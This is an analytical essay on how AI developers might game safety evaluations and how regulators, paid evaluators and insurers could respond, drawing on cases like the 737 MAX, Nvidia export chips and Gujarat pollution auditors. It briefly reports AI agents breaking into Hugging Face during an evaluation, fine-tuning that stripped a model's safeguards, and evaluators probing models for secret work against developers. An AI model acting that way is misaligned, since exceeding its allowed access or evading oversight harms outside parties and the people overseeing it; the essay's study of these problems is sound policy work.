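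Both studies suggest that a retest trigger can discourage changes, including good ones. If Orrin develops a better filter for its assistant but must wait months for a new evaluation before installing it, the company may keep the old one. The risk is smaller if the rule gives safety fixes a faster route.

A precise trigger causes a different problem, because companies can divide work to stay below it. In 2003 the Environmental Protection Agency tried to define routine replacement partly by cost, exempting work worth up to 20% of the value of the equipment it served. Critics pointed out that an owner could rebuild most of a plant in stages, each below the limit. A federal court struck down the rule in 2006.

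AI developers could quickly split a large update into smaller ones to avoid an evaluation. Suppose a rule requires a new evaluation only when an update increases the total computation used to train a model by at least 10%. Eight successive updates of 9% would roughly double the total without triggering an evaluation. The regulator could prevent this by comparing each new version with the last one evaluated, rather than with the version just before it.

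### An old certificate for a new aircraft

Boeing's 737 MAX entered service in 2017 under an amended version of the certificate the FAA issued for the 737 in 1967. An amended certificate lets a manufacturer keep older standards for parts it hasn't changed. Boeing also wanted the FAA to decide that pilots who already flew the 737 wouldn't need simulator training for the new model. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots did need that training.

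The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines further forward on the wings than earlier 737s. This affected how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. According to the House Transportation Committee's 2020 report on the aircraft, Boeing employees worried in 2013 that presenting MCAS as a new function could mean more certification work and training, so they proposed describing it outside the company as an addition to an existing system. Boeing later increased how far MCAS could move the tail in one activation, from 0.6 degrees to 2.5, and the FAA officials deciding on pilot training didn't know about the change.

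MCAS contributed to the crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to resolve a criminal charge that it had conspired to defraud the FAA officials responsible for training requirements.

Manufacturers have good reasons to base a new aircraft on an existing one. Engineers already know how most of the design behaves, and pilots who switch between similar aircraft may make fewer mistakes. An official US committee concluded in 2020 that certifying the MAX as an entirely new aircraft wouldn't necessarily have made it safer. An international panel of regulators found that the FAA hadn't assessed MCAS as a complete, integrated function.

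These findings suggest that the amended certificate mattered less than what Boeing told the FAA about the change. A retest rule for AI could have the same problem if the developer decided how to describe an update. Orrin could call a new ability to search chemical databases an improvement to its search tool, and the evaluator might never look at it.

### Chips built to the limit

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of chips that combined high computing speed with a connection speed of at least 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's A100 exceeded the computing threshold and just met the connection threshold. The company soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which computed as fast but had a connection speed of 400 gigabytes per second. It later offered them the H800, a similarly slowed version of its more powerful H100.

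The H800 was still very useful for AI. DeepSeek said it trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. In October 2023 the US government dropped connection speed from the rule and relied on measures of computing power, including the amount per unit of chip area. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has about 15% of the H100's computing power by the rule's main measure but has faster memory, which helps when running large models. The government began requiring licences for the H20 in April 2025, and in July said it would grant them.

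This is the clearest of the four cases, because Nvidia openly designed its chips around the limits. Doing so was lawful, and a company can reasonably expect to be allowed to sell products that fall below a published limit. Whether the redesign defeated the rule depends on how well the limit reflected the government's concern. The first limit reflected it poorly, because Nvidia could comply by reducing the connection speed without reducing the computing speed, whereas the H20 gave up much more performance.

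A regulator can update a limit after companies have designed around it, as the US did within about a year. This is harder with AI models, because a developer may already have published the weights of a model that fell just below the old limit.

### Two models that fail apart and pass together

A company can also divide a service among several models. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) ask when a regulator can exclude every non-compliant provider and keep every compliant one. In their scheme, the regulator charges an entry fee and offers licences whose value depends on the test results. As in the contracts of Bates and colleagues, a non-compliant provider should expect to earn no more than the fee, so it stays away, while a compliant provider should expect to earn more.

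They prove that such a scheme exists if and only if systems exactly on the boundary count as non-compliant, and so does every mixture of non-compliant systems. A mixture is a service that randomly sends each request to one of several models.

Suppose a system fails if it gives dangerous answers to at least 10% of the questions on either a chemistry test or a hacking test. Orrin has two models.

| System | Dangerous chemistry answers | Dangerous hacking answers | Result |
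|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 18% | 0% | Fails the chemistry test |
| Model B | 0% | 18% | Fails the hacking test |
| Service that sends half of requests to each | 9% | 9% | Passes both |

Orrin has made neither model safer. If users ask equal numbers of chemistry and hacking questions, they get as many dangerous answers from the mixed service as from either model alone. Someone who asks the same chemistry question three times has an 87.5% chance of reaching Model A at least once.

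The regulator can't solve this by adjusting the licences. Suppose the entry fee is $10 million and the regulator designs each licence so that neither Model A nor Model B would earn more than that on average. The mixed service behaves like A half the time and like B the other half, so its expected earnings are the average of theirs, which is also at most $10 million. Orrin therefore wouldn't enter the mixed service, even though it complies with the rule. Any licence that made the mixed service profitable would also make A or B profitable.

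If mixtures of failing systems always fail, the regulator can separate each compliant system from all the failing ones with a straight line (or its equivalent in more dimensions). It can then use that line to design a licence that pays enough for the compliant system and too little for the failing ones.

A single test with a limit on the average rate of dangerous answers meets the condition. Two models that both fail the chemistry test will still fail it when mixed, because the average of two rates of at least 10% is at least 10%. A checklist can break the condition because a mix of two models that fail different tests can pass all of them.

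The proof treats the evidence as one draw from the system's behaviour. With thousands of answers, an evaluator could distinguish the mixed service from either model, but the checklist would still require it to approve the service. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues illustrate this with a simulation in which the regulator bans three patterns of results and a provider mixes them equally. The provider got a licence when the regulator compared it with each banned pattern separately, because the mixture matched none of them, but not when the regulator also banned all mixtures of the three.

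Banning all mixtures would also exclude some single models. In the Orrin example, the ban means failing any system whose two rates add up to 10% or more. That excludes the mixed service, but also a single model that gives dangerous answers to 6% of the questions on each test. The regulator could instead fail systems whose two rates average 8% or more. The single model would then pass, but so would one that gave dangerous answers to 15% of chemistry questions and no hacking questions.

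The theorem assumes that the evaluator sees only the service's outputs. If it could test Model A and Model B separately, it could require both to pass. Companies already save money by sending easy requests to cheap models and hard ones to expensive models. Because this practice isn't suspicious, an evaluator should probably ask for access to each model routinely.

### When only the downstream firm has a duty

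Many AI products involve two firms, one that builds a general model and another that adapts it for a particular use. A regulator might place the safety duty on the second firm because that firm knows how people will use the product. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how this can make the final product less safe.

In the paper's model, the upstream developer chooses a level of safety, and the downstream firm can add to it. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two firms share the revenue. In the numerical example, revenue equals the final level of safety, and each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds. With no regulation and an equal split of revenue, each firm adds 0.25, so the product's final safety level is 0.50.

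The regulator then requires the downstream firm to sell nothing below 0.49. The firms were already doing better than that, but the developer can now cut its own safety work, because the downstream firm must make up the difference or leave the market. In the paper's example, the firms also renegotiate how they share the revenue, and the developer ends up with about 88% of it. The last column below applies the paper's formulas to the case where the firms keep the equal split.

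| | No regulation | Minimum of 0.49, new revenue split | Minimum of 0.49, equal split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety added by the developer | 0.25 | 0.245 | 0 |
| Safety added by the downstream firm | 0.25 | 0.245 | 0.49 |
| Final safety | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Developer's profit | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| Downstream firm's profit | 0.19 | 0 | Almost 0 |

The fall in final safety is tiny here, but a weaker rule can reduce safety more. If the firms split revenue equally, a minimum of 0.38 is already enough to make the developer stop its safety work, because it earns slightly more that way. The downstream firm then adds only the required 0.38, and final safety falls by almost a quarter.

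Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this kind, some minimum safety requirement reduces safety whenever both firms get a share of the revenue. Any such minimum is lower than the safety level the firms would reach without regulation. A minimum at or above that level can't reduce safety, because the downstream firm has to meet it.

Regulating both firms can work much better. If the developer must reach a safety level of 0.5 and the final product must reach 1, safety doubles, and with an equal split each firm earns 0.25, more than it would without regulation. The firms couldn't achieve this through a private promise, because the downstream firm would gain by cutting back on safety once the developer had done its part.

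This theoretical result assumes that customers will pay for safety, that nobody breaks the rule, and that the downstream firm can make up for what the developer leaves out. A firm that adapts a chemistry model can filter the model's answers, but it may not be able to remove dangerous knowledge from the model. A downstream evaluation that checks only the filtered answers might then pass a product whose model still contains that knowledge.

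### Training-compute thresholds

EU law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The provider then has to evaluate the model, reduce its serious risks and notify the European Commission. California's SB 53 and the proposed FRONTIER Act use a threshold of 10²⁶.

A developer could stay under a threshold by training less, or by leaving some of the computation out of its count. The Commission's 2025 guidelines narrow the second option by counting computation used to generate synthetic training data. Otherwise a developer could use a large model to generate training data for a smaller one and count only the smaller model's training.

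There doesn't seem to be good evidence of bunching below either threshold. It would be hard to find, because few models come close, whereas the French study had data on about 200,000 manufacturing firms. Most leading developers also don't publish how much computation they used. Outside estimates can easily be wrong by a factor of two, so they can't reliably distinguish a model at 0.9 × 10²⁵ operations from one at 1.8 × 10²⁵.

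Even if unusually many models fell below a threshold, regulation might not be the reason. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had used less computation to train GPT-5 than its predecessor GPT-4.5. It attributed this to the large gains then available from the later stages of training. If developers can get more capability from less computation, some dangerous models will fall below a fixed threshold even if nobody is trying to avoid it.

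### When does a modified model need a new evaluation?

The Commission's guidelines also define when a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes a provider with duties of its own. The main test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation that went into training the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, another company could use up to 10²⁵ without becoming a provider. When the guidelines came out, the Commission expected few modifications to exceed this threshold.

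The guidelines treat later development by the same provider as part of the same model, and the provider's duties continue throughout. The original developer therefore can't use this allowance to have its own updates regulated lightly as separate models.

Under the one-third rule, small firms don't have to document and evaluate a model they have barely changed. But the amount of computation used to modify a model is a poor guide to how much the modification changes the danger. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, Qi and colleagues (2023) removed many of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards by training it on ten harmful examples for less than $0.20, which took far less than a third of the computation used in the original training.

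No company is publicly known to have kept a modification just below the one-third threshold to escape these duties, and few could afford one that large at current training costs. The more realistic worry is that a company will make a small but dangerous change for ordinary reasons and never have to report it. The American AI Security Act would instead require a new review after a "substantial modification", which could cover such a change, but only if someone recognises it as substantial.

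### Previews and experimental releases

Developers often release a model first as a preview or experiment. This can make a launch safer if the developer limits access, monitors use and fixes problems before a wider release. It can also let the developer reach many users before meeting the obligations of a full launch.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experimental model on 25 March 2025 and opened it to free users within days. About three weeks later, it published a model card, which describes the model and its safety tests. Google said it had tested the model before release and planned to publish the card when the model became generally available. In August, 60 British politicians signed a letter accusing the company of breaking the safety commitments it had made in 2024. Hersey (2025), in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing*, also reports that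 civil society groups were concerned that Google DeepMind was failing to keep its commitments because of a novel way of releasing models.

Free users had Google's "experimental" model for weeks before they could read about its safety tests, and the label did not reduce the number of free users. This is evidence that a label can delay disclosure, but it doesn't show that Google skipped an evaluation or chose the label to avoid one.

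Classifying a model as non-frontier can have a similar effect. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a separate safety report, saying it didn't need one because GPT-4.1 wasn't a frontier model. This was reasonable, since the company already had more capable models and GPT-4.1 introduced no new way of using them. But OpenAI made that classification itself and benefited from it.

Under California's SB 53, giving others a model mainly so that they can help develop or evaluate it doesn't count as deploying it. Outside testers need this exception because they have to see the model before its public safety report is ready. A developer could try to exploit the exception by claiming it for a "research preview" with a million users, though a court would probably reject that claim. A limit on the number of users would be harder to exploit than a rule based on why they were given access.

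### One model with two names

Anthropic has a good reason to offer one model in two versions, Fable 5 for the public and the less restricted Mythos 5. People defending a network need some of the same abilities as people attacking one, so a single version for everyone would either block useful defensive work or help attackers.

An evaluator that treated Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as separate products could still make a mistake, because a good result for Fable 5 depends on its safeguards, and a user who gets past them may reach the underlying model's abilities. Anthropic and the US government disagreed about how far this happened in June. A sensible evaluation would test the shared model without safeguards, test how well each set of safeguards holds up, and check who can get access to Mythos 5.

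There is no sign that Anthropic used the two names to avoid an evaluation. It disclosed that they were the same model, and the government's export controls covered both. Tiered access would be more worrying if a developer had only the restricted version tested and then gradually added customers to the other. Each addition might look like a small change, even if the total came close to a public release.

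### Using a model without releasing it

A developer can get a lot of value from a model before release by having staff use it to write code, analyse experiments or help build the next model. If the rules require an evaluation only before release, a developer that expects its model to fail can put off the evaluation and keep those benefits.

Suppose Orrin's assistant would earn $1 billion if sold and could save the company $300 million in research costs if kept in-house. A failed evaluation would cost Orrin the $1 billion but not the $300 million, so Orrin would still have good reason to repair the assistant and sell it. As internal use becomes more valuable, though, the company can wait longer and tolerate more failures.

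A model that is used only internally can still cause harm outside the company. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation. A requirement that applied only at release wouldn't have stopped them. But banning all internal use would go too far, because developers have to run a model to find out what is wrong with it.

Existing laws vary widely in how they treat internal use. California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. China's rules on generative AI services exempt companies that develop or use such systems without offering them to the public. The EU AI Act can exempt a model used only for internal processes if those processes aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. It's unclear whether a model that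 writes most of a company's code would qualify for the EU exemption.

No public evidence shows that a developer has kept a model in-house to avoid an evaluation. That is only mildly reassuring, because American developers don't yet face a legal requirement to pass one before release. China does have such a requirement, so comparing how Chinese companies use filed and unfiled models would be more informative, but companies have no reason to announce models they never offered to the public.

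## What changes when the developer chooses and pays the evaluator?

Several American proposals would let an AI developer hire its own evaluator. That would allow evaluator shopping, in which the developer picks the evaluator most likely to pass its system. A developer that does this may need only one attempt, rather than resubmitting its system to the same evaluator in the hope of a different result.

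Suppose the state has licensed ten evaluators. Nine would each pass Orrin's dangerous chemistry assistant 5% of the time, and one careless one would pass it 60% of the time. If the state assigned evaluators at random, the assistant would have a 10.5% chance of passing. If Orrin can find and hire the careless one, the chance is 60%. When developers choose, the quality of the worst evaluator therefore matters more than the average, because developers of dangerous systems will tend to hire that evaluator.

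Shopping for an evaluator can also work when every evaluator is equally careful. If five evaluators each write their own questions, Orrin gets five fairly independent attempts, which it wouldn't get from one evaluator that reuses its questions. At the earlier figure of 1.3% per attempt, it has about a 6% chance of passing at least once. A limit on attempts won't prevent this unless it applies to the total across all evaluators.

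### Why an evaluator might be lenient

An evaluator that depends on developers for its income has a reason to be lenient. Suppose an evaluator makes $2 million a year from the developer Orrin, expects to keep the contract for ten years, and will lose it if it fails Orrin's system. The evaluator's licence is worth $50 million, and the state catches 10% of false passes and revokes the licence each time. Failing the system costs the evaluator $20 million, while a false pass costs it $5 million on average. The state would have to catch more than 40% of false passes for a false pass to cost the evaluator more than losing the contract.

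An evaluator can also profit from a reputation for strictness if customers trust its pass more and developers of safe systems will pay extra for it. But this is less likely under a deployment gate, because a pass from any licensed evaluator gives access to the same market. AI evaluators would also have very few large clients, so losing one could cost them much of their income.

### Factory auditors in Gujarat

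A two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested what happens when companies no longer choose and pay their auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's pollution regulator and described it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Since 1996, factories likely to pollute heavily had been required to hire an auditor, who visited three times a year, measured their pollution and reported to the regulator.

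Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical plant in the study would have cost around 40,000. Many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements, even though the rules looked strict. Auditors needed recertification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports.

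Of 473 plants, the researchers randomly chose 240 to keep the old system. For the other 233, they assigned an auditor at random and paid a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

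Under the old system, the audits were very unreliable. Auditors reported that 7% of plants were over the limit for particulates (soot and dust from boilers), while the back-checks found that 59% were. Auditors put 73% of plants between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, but only 19% of the back-check readings fell in that range. The auditors seem to have written down numbers that would pass without looking suspiciously good.

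Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this to about 5%. Some auditors still skewed their reports: 39% of their particulate readings fell in the narrow band just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at plants where the researchers had assigned and paid them. So the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. This matters for AI because most proposals rely on licensing competent evaluators, and a competent evaluator may still write a lenient report for a client it wants to keep.

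The plants also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system, mainly because they discharged less pollution into water. This effect is partly due to a few extremely dirty plants in the other group. It falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the most extreme readings, though they had good reasons to think those readings were real.

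The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. Pollution fell mostly at the dirtiest plants, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for plants far above the limit. More honest reports exposed those plants to penalties that dishonest reports had helped them avoid.

The experiment tested all the changes as one package, so it can't show which of them mattered most. Weaker evidence suggests that paying for accuracy helped, because the pollution that auditors reported jumped when the bonuses began. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the changes depend on each other. A randomly assigned auditor could still skip the measurements if the fee didn't cover them, and a well-paid one could still take a bribe if nobody checked its work.

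### Garages and credit-rating agencies

Competition among evaluators can make them more lenient. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) studied 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 garages in New York State. Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars, and were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed. The pass rates alone don't prove that competition was the cause, because areas with many garages may differ in other ways. But the risk of losing customers gives garages a reason to be lenient.

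New York limits what garages can charge for an inspection, which leaves leniency as one of the few ways to compete. The Gujarat experiment also fixed the fee, but it took away the plants' choice of auditor. If a regulator fixed evaluators' fees but still let AI developers choose their evaluator, evaluators might compete on leniency, as garages can.

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay, and the company selling a bond usually pays for its rating. Skreta and Veldkamp's *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (2009) shows how ratings can be too favourable even if every agency is honest. In their model, each agency makes an unbiased estimate, and the seller looks at several and publishes only the best. The seller gains little from choosing when the asset is simple, because the agencies nearly agree, but they disagree more about complex assets, so the best rating can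 be far too high.

When sellers can pick the highest rating, having more agencies to choose from increases the bias. If the agencies' errors follow a bell curve, the better of two honest ratings is too high by 0.56 standard deviations on average, and the best of five by 1.16. AI systems are probably more like complex assets than simple ones, since competent evaluators can easily disagree about how dangerous an AI model is. Having investors commission the ratings would reduce the bias, but in the economic model, too few people might then be willing to pay for any rating.

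Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, examined whether the agencies had honestly rated collateralised debt obligations, which are bundles of loans or bonds that banks sold in slices before the 2008 financial crisis. Slices with top ratings from both Moody's and Standard & Poor's defaulted more often than slices with a top rating from only one. They should have been safer if the agencies were honest and sellers only hid bad ratings. The agencies had also raised ratings above what their own models supported when a competitor's assumptions were more lenient.

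This suggests that the agencies were catering to sellers. Duflo and colleagues cite a similar result from Strobl and Xia, who compared an issuer-paid agency's ratings with an investor-paid agency's ratings of the same companies. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

If evaluators report honestly but developers hide the bad results, a regulator can make developers disclose every evaluation they commission. Disclosure won't help much if the evaluators have already softened their reports. Under the proposed FRONTIER Act, a developer couldn't hide a bad report, because the Commerce Department would get it too. But a verifier that wanted to keep the contract could still recommend fewer corrections.

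### Private verifiers for AI

Several governments are considering independent verification organisations for AI, so the dispute over paying evaluators is now a practical one. Supporters argue that officials understand advanced AI less well than the companies building it, and that rules written in advance can't keep up with the technology. They say private verifiers could hire specialists, update their tests quickly and compete to improve them, while the state would set the goals and could withdraw a bad verifier's licence.

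In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes a voluntary version that protects certified developers from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes these organisations, argues for verification in a Washington Examiner opinion article, *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*. It says transparency laws leave developers "grading their own homework" and compares verification to an independent crash test.

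The argument about expertise is strong because the government may not know what to measure in AI, whereas Gujarat's auditors knew how to measure soot but weren't rewarded for doing it. But the argument about competition depends on who the customer is. Developers that buy evaluations will reward verifiers for being fast, cheap and easy to work with, and some will also reward leniency. The threat of losing a licence isn't reassuring by itself, because Gujarat's auditors faced that threat too.

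AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects mainly to the conflict of interest that arises when developers select and pay the organisations that certify them. It points out that developers would typically do so under both the FRONTIER Act and the state schemes. Connecticut's pilot, for example, allows up to five verifiers, whose certificates would help a developer in court.

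Supporters have conceded some of this. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* argues that verification should be mandatory for catastrophic risks and voluntary for ordinary harm to people and property, and it accepts that a competitive market suits the voluntary part better. That seems right, because a customer who doubts a voluntary certificate can ignore it, but the public can't opt out of a catastrophic risk. A single verifier would stop developers from shopping for a lenient one, but it could become slow, or too close to the few companies it oversees.

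Another option is to keep several verifiers and stop developers from choosing among them. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a common fund, run by an independent nonprofit, that would select and pay the assessors. The Gujarat scheme also paid auditors centrally, but it assigned them at random. Random assignment may be difficult if only two or three organisations can test a model for a particular danger.

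### Would insurers be stricter?

The Institute for Law and AI's preferred alternative is mandatory liability insurance. An evaluator keeps its fee even if it wrongly approves a system, whereas an insurer that makes the same mistake may have to pay for the harm. Insurers would therefore have their own reason to inspect developers, and could charge more for a dangerous system or refuse to cover it.

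Some people expect insurers to do this without being told to. In Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026), Miles Brundage suggests that insurers, investors and large business customers could push AI companies towards audits. The AI Underwriting Company helps fund his institute, so at least one firm in the insurance business sees some value in audits.

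But insurers may not be able to judge the risks that matter most. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, identifies their lack of information as the basic problem. Insurers can't see which models their clients use or whether the claimed safeguards exist, so it's hard for them to tell careful clients from careless ones, or to notice when a client takes more risks because it has insurance. The analysis adds that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed good ways to verify clients' security.

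Many insurers are trying to avoid AI risk. According to Insurance Business' *AI must be blocked until independently audited, says Anthropic chief*, an industry body introduced standard wording in January 2026 that lets insurers exclude AI from their policies. Beazley, Chubb and Munich Re offer AI cover through Google Cloud, but such arrangements are still exceptions. A legal requirement to carry insurance would increase demand for cover, but it might stop developers from operating if no insurer would sell it.

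Catastrophes are especially hard to insure. Suppose an AI system has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm, and the insurer covers the first $1 billion. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but the insurer expects to pay only $1 million. An inspection that halved the risk would reduce the expected harm by $50 million a year, but the insurer's expected payout by only $500,000. If the inspection cost $2 million, the insurer wouldn't pay for it unless the law required it.

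Insurers also compete for clients. If one believes the annual risk is 1 in 1,000 and a rival believes it is 1 in 10,000, the rival can offer a much lower price and win the contract. Even if the rival is wrong, it has a 99% chance of going ten years without a claim. An insurer that demands expensive safeguards could lose clients in the same way. A careless insurer quickly loses out to competitors when claims are frequent, as they are for cars, but this may take decades when claims are rare.

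Insurance should therefore work better for privacy breaches or faulty advice than for the disasters that most AI deployment gates are meant to prevent. American nuclear plants get their first layer of liability cover from a single pool of insurers, so they can't switch to a more lenient insurer. A similar pool could prevent AI developers from switching, but the regulator would have to monitor its prices and standards because it would have no competitors.

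### Paying evaluators for what they catch

If neither developers nor insurers are reliable paymasters, the government could pay evaluators itself. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) show in *Both Eyes Open* how paying them a bounty for each unsafe system they catch can fail.

In the model, AI companies race to bring a new product to market, and those that neglect safety get there faster. Each evaluator decides whether to spend money on good tools and staff. Evaluators that do catch an unsafe company 60% of the time, while the others never catch one. The companies see how much effort the evaluator has made before they decide how safe to be.

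Suppose being careful costs one unit of money and the government payment is 1.2 units. Under a bounty, the evaluator gets the payment only if it catches an unsafe company. Under what Bova and colleagues call vigilant incentives, it gets the payment by default and loses it if it misses unsafe behaviour. The table shows an evaluator's average profit, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| What the companies do | Bounty, careful evaluator | Bounty, careless evaluator | Vigilant, careful evaluator | Vigilant, careless evaluator |
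|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always act safely | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Never act safely | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Act safely only if the evaluator is careful | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The last row shows why the bounty fails. When the evaluator is careful, companies act safely, so the evaluator catches nobody and earns nothing for its effort. It then becomes careless, and the companies go back to being unsafe. A larger bounty doesn't help. With a bounty of five units, a careful evaluator would make a good profit if companies never acted safely, but it would still lose one unit if they responded by acting safely.

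Vigilant incentives pay the evaluator for deterring unsafe behaviour, so it can afford to stay careful when there is nothing to catch. But if companies are always safe, a careless evaluator earns more than a careful one, and in the model some evaluators become complacent until unsafe behaviour returns. Strict oversight can also slow companies down when the risk is too small to justify it. With these payments, catching about 60% of unsafe companies gives roughly the best balance.

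The scheme depends heavily on the government finding out when an evaluator has missed something. In the model, it always does, so the payment only has to be just above the cost of being careful. If the government found only one miss in ten, the payment would have to be more than ten times that cost. If it found one in five, perhaps through back-checks like Gujarat's, the payment would have to be more than five times the cost. Back-checks would be harder for AI, because a second team can miss the same hidden danger as the first.

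Bova and colleagues describe private evaluators competing for AI developers' business, but in their calculations an evaluator's income doesn't depend on whether developers choose it. The model therefore doesn't show whether vigilant incentives would still work if developers could shop for an evaluator. A developer might pay a lenient evaluator enough to outweigh the evaluator's risk of losing the government's money.

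### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Later that month, both companies signed a White House accord in which developers pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The commitments are voluntary, and each company chooses its own evaluators.

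Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, had begun work on these terms. Six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessors, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV, *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models.

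Publication was harder to agree on. Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic now says it can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrow redactions, and METR can publicly object to them without revealing what they cover.

Other evaluators get less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, and it needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights after this review. That could be a sensible way to build trust, but it also gives SecureBio a reason not to upset the company.

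The evaluators also differ in how they are funded. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models. In August, METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, so it doesn't need Anthropic's money. It still needs Anthropic's cooperation, because a developer can withhold access to its models.

By contrast, Anthropic will pay the consultancy Accenture directly for evaluations, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic and Accenture have also run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developers they assess. Accenture is large enough to survive losing the evaluation contract, but a harsh report could put the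 rest of the partnership at risk.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. METR can set its own priorities within the agreed access. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models might secretly work against their developer and whether OpenAI would notice.

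Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumours, but an evaluator may first hear about the worst problems from staff. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

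The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that these limited projects fall short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. He is particularly doubtful about Goodfire, whose main audience will be OpenAI's own researchers and whose work looks to him like contracting. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and was turned down. Refusing such an offer shows some independence, but the possibility of another gives an evaluator a reason to stay on good terms with the developer.

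It is also unclear what would happen if one of these evaluators found a serious problem. In Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026), Bogen, who leads AI governance work at the Center for Democracy & Technology, argues that outside testers can't change companies' behaviour without other tools to back them up. Gujarat's auditors had that backing because the regulator could close a factory or cut off its electricity.

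## Which rules weaken these incentives, and what do they cost?

A regulator can reduce the profit from submitting an unsafe system, make the test harder to game, or keep checking systems after release. Each gives developers something new to avoid. AI regulators have barely tried these measures, so the evidence comes mostly from calculation and other fields.

### Fees, waiting periods and caps on attempts

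In the earlier example, a developer knows its system is unsafe. Each attempt costs it $10 million and has an independent 5% chance of passing, and approval is worth $1 billion. The table shows how three kinds of rule would affect this developer and a second developer, whose system is safe and passes 90% of the time. Both can try as often as they like, except under the cap on attempts.

| Rule | Unsafe developer's expected profit | Chance that the unsafe system passes | Average cost of the rule to the safe developer |
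|---|---|---|---|
| No fee, cap or penalty | $800 million | 100% eventually | None |
| Fee of $20 million per attempt | $400 million | 100% eventually | $22 million |
| Fee of $50 million per attempt | None, so it doesn't apply | 0% | $56 million |
| Cap of three attempts | $114 million | 14% | $1 million |
| Penalty of $50 million per failure | None, so it doesn't apply | 0% | $6 million |

A $20 million fee halves the unsafe developer's profit but doesn't stop it from retrying until it passes. A fee above $40 million would stop it, but the safe developer would have to pay it too. A penalty for failing falls mostly on unsafe systems, so it deters the unsafe developer while costing the safe one about a tenth as much as the fee would.

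A cap of three attempts leaves the unsafe system with a 14% chance of passing, and its developer has an incentive to use all three. But a cap works much better than a penalty when developers learn from their failures. In the earlier example, where the developer's chance of passing doubles with each attempt, a $42 million penalty still left an expected gain of about $670 million, while a cap of three attempts would cut it to about $5 million. A regulator that doesn't know whether a developer learns from its failures should probably use both a cap and a penalty.

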